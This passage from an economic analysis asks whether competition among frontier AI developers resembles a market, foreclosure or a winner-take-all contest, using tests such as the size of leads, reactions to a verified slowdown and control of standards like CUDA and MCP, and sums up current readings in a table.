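A company that falls behind in a market should cut back or specialise if it can't cover its costs. Under foreclosure, it leaves because it can't get chips or reach customers, even though people want its product. Under contest theory, it may either give up or compete harder, so its spending alone is poor evidence. The test is whether it spends more without expecting more sales.

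Google fought back in 2026 and SpaceX rented out capacity. Anthropic also began with less compute than OpenAI and has increased its spending faster, about fourfold a year compared with threefold, according to Epoch AI's *Publications*. Its sales rose faster too, which a market explains well. Meta is harder to explain because at the end of 2025 it had almost as much compute for frontier AI as Anthropic but far less visible income from models. It may want a share of the contest's prize, or it may simply expect better AI to sell more advertising. Separate accounts for its AI laboratory would help show which.

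The size of leads is more informative. In a competitive market, followers copy the leader and the gap closes. Under foreclosure, the gap stays open if followers lack an essential input. In a contest, it grows if AI systems speed up the leader's research. Open models trail closed ones by about four months on general capability. Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with gaps ranging from four to 14 months, according to Epoch AI.

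A single measurement of the gap between the leading laboratory and its rivals can be misleading, because the gap moves in cycles. SemiAnalysis describes one laboratory making an advance and jumping ahead, then the others working out how it was done and catching up. A fair comparison therefore uses the same stage of different cycles. Suppose the gap peaks at 12 months in one cycle, shrinks to four, and peaks at eight in the next. Someone who saw only the growth from four months to eight might think the lead was becoming permanent, although the peaks were falling.

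The leaders' advantage in released models has shown no lasting growth. Nobody has comparable data on models that developers use only internally, where a gap from self-improving AI would appear first.

### An offer to slow down together

A developer's response to a proposed agreement with verification would be good evidence of whether it is competing in a market or a contest, if the terms required it to give something up. A company that cares about profit should accept if fewer accidents and lower research costs outweigh the lost sales. A company trying to shut out rivals would want the agreement to keep followers where they are. In a contest, the leader should reject any terms that let followers catch up, even if inspectors can prevent cheating, because it would lose the lead it values.

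Nobody has made such an offer, so the only evidence is public statements, and Anthropic's differ. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes from the prospectus that the company will not slow down on its own. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO* reports that on the day of the listing, Amodei promised to take as long as necessary to be confident that its systems were safe, whatever the business or political pressure. A formal offer with inspectors, a start date and free entry for followers would be more revealing than either statement. A refusal would still need careful interpretation, since a developer might distrust the inspectors or fear an antitrust case.

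### Who keeps control of a standard

A company in a competitive market will share control of a standard if that brings in enough new business. A company trying to foreclose rivals keeps control and uses it to make their products worse. In a contest, a company keeps control even when sharing would earn it more.

Nvidia has kept CUDA closed, which is consistent with shutting out rivals, because opening it would help competitors and add few customers. Anthropic gave away MCP, though two of its employees kept a veto over changes. So far this is consistent with competition for customers, but the test will come when a proposed change would help OpenAI and hurt Anthropic. A public record of vetoes and the reasons for them would show how the two employees use their power. A veto could also have an innocent explanation, such as a security flaw in the proposal.

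### Readings by company and by layer

| Test | Competitive market | Foreclosure | Contest | Current reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Research or customers | Research only while it adds to sales | Reserved chips sit idle | Research continues past that point | Unclear; falling relative to sales at Anthropic |
| Time in-house | Release when ready | Own products get the model first | Own researchers keep it | Unclear; months, often with a safety reason |
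| Repayment by customers | Expected sales cover commitments | Sales cover them once rivals lack chips | Commitments exceed expected sales | Market for Anthropic; a longer bet for OpenAI |
| Compute for rivals | Sell to the highest bidder | Refuse if exclusion pays better | Refuse even the better offer | Market, though refusals are hidden |
| Laggards | Cut back or specialise | Leave for lack of chips or customers | Give up, or spend without expecting sales | Mixed; Meta is the hardest to explain |
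| Leads | Shrink | Last where inputs are scarce | Grow | Market for released models; no data on internal ones |
| Verified slowdown | Accept if it saves more than it costs | Accept if followers must stay behind | Leader refuses to let followers catch up | Untested |
| Control of a standard | Share it to gain sales | Keep it to weaken rivals | Keep it even at a loss | Market for MCP; foreclosure for CUDA |

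Whether competition looks like a market or a contest depends on the layer of the supply chain. Cloud companies mostly behave like sellers in a market, even towards rivals. Nvidia's software fits foreclosure better. The signs of a contest are clearest among governments, since the United States gives up chip sales to China to slow China's progress and says openly that it wants to stay dominant.

The developers also differ. Anthropic's commitments can be explained as a bet on sales, though its research and unreleased models could also reflect another motive. OpenAI is making a similar bet with less revenue and larger losses. SpaceX mainly rents computing capacity to its rivals. Google and Meta could be using advertising revenue to fund either a commercial business or a contest for control, and neither company publishes the figures that would show which.
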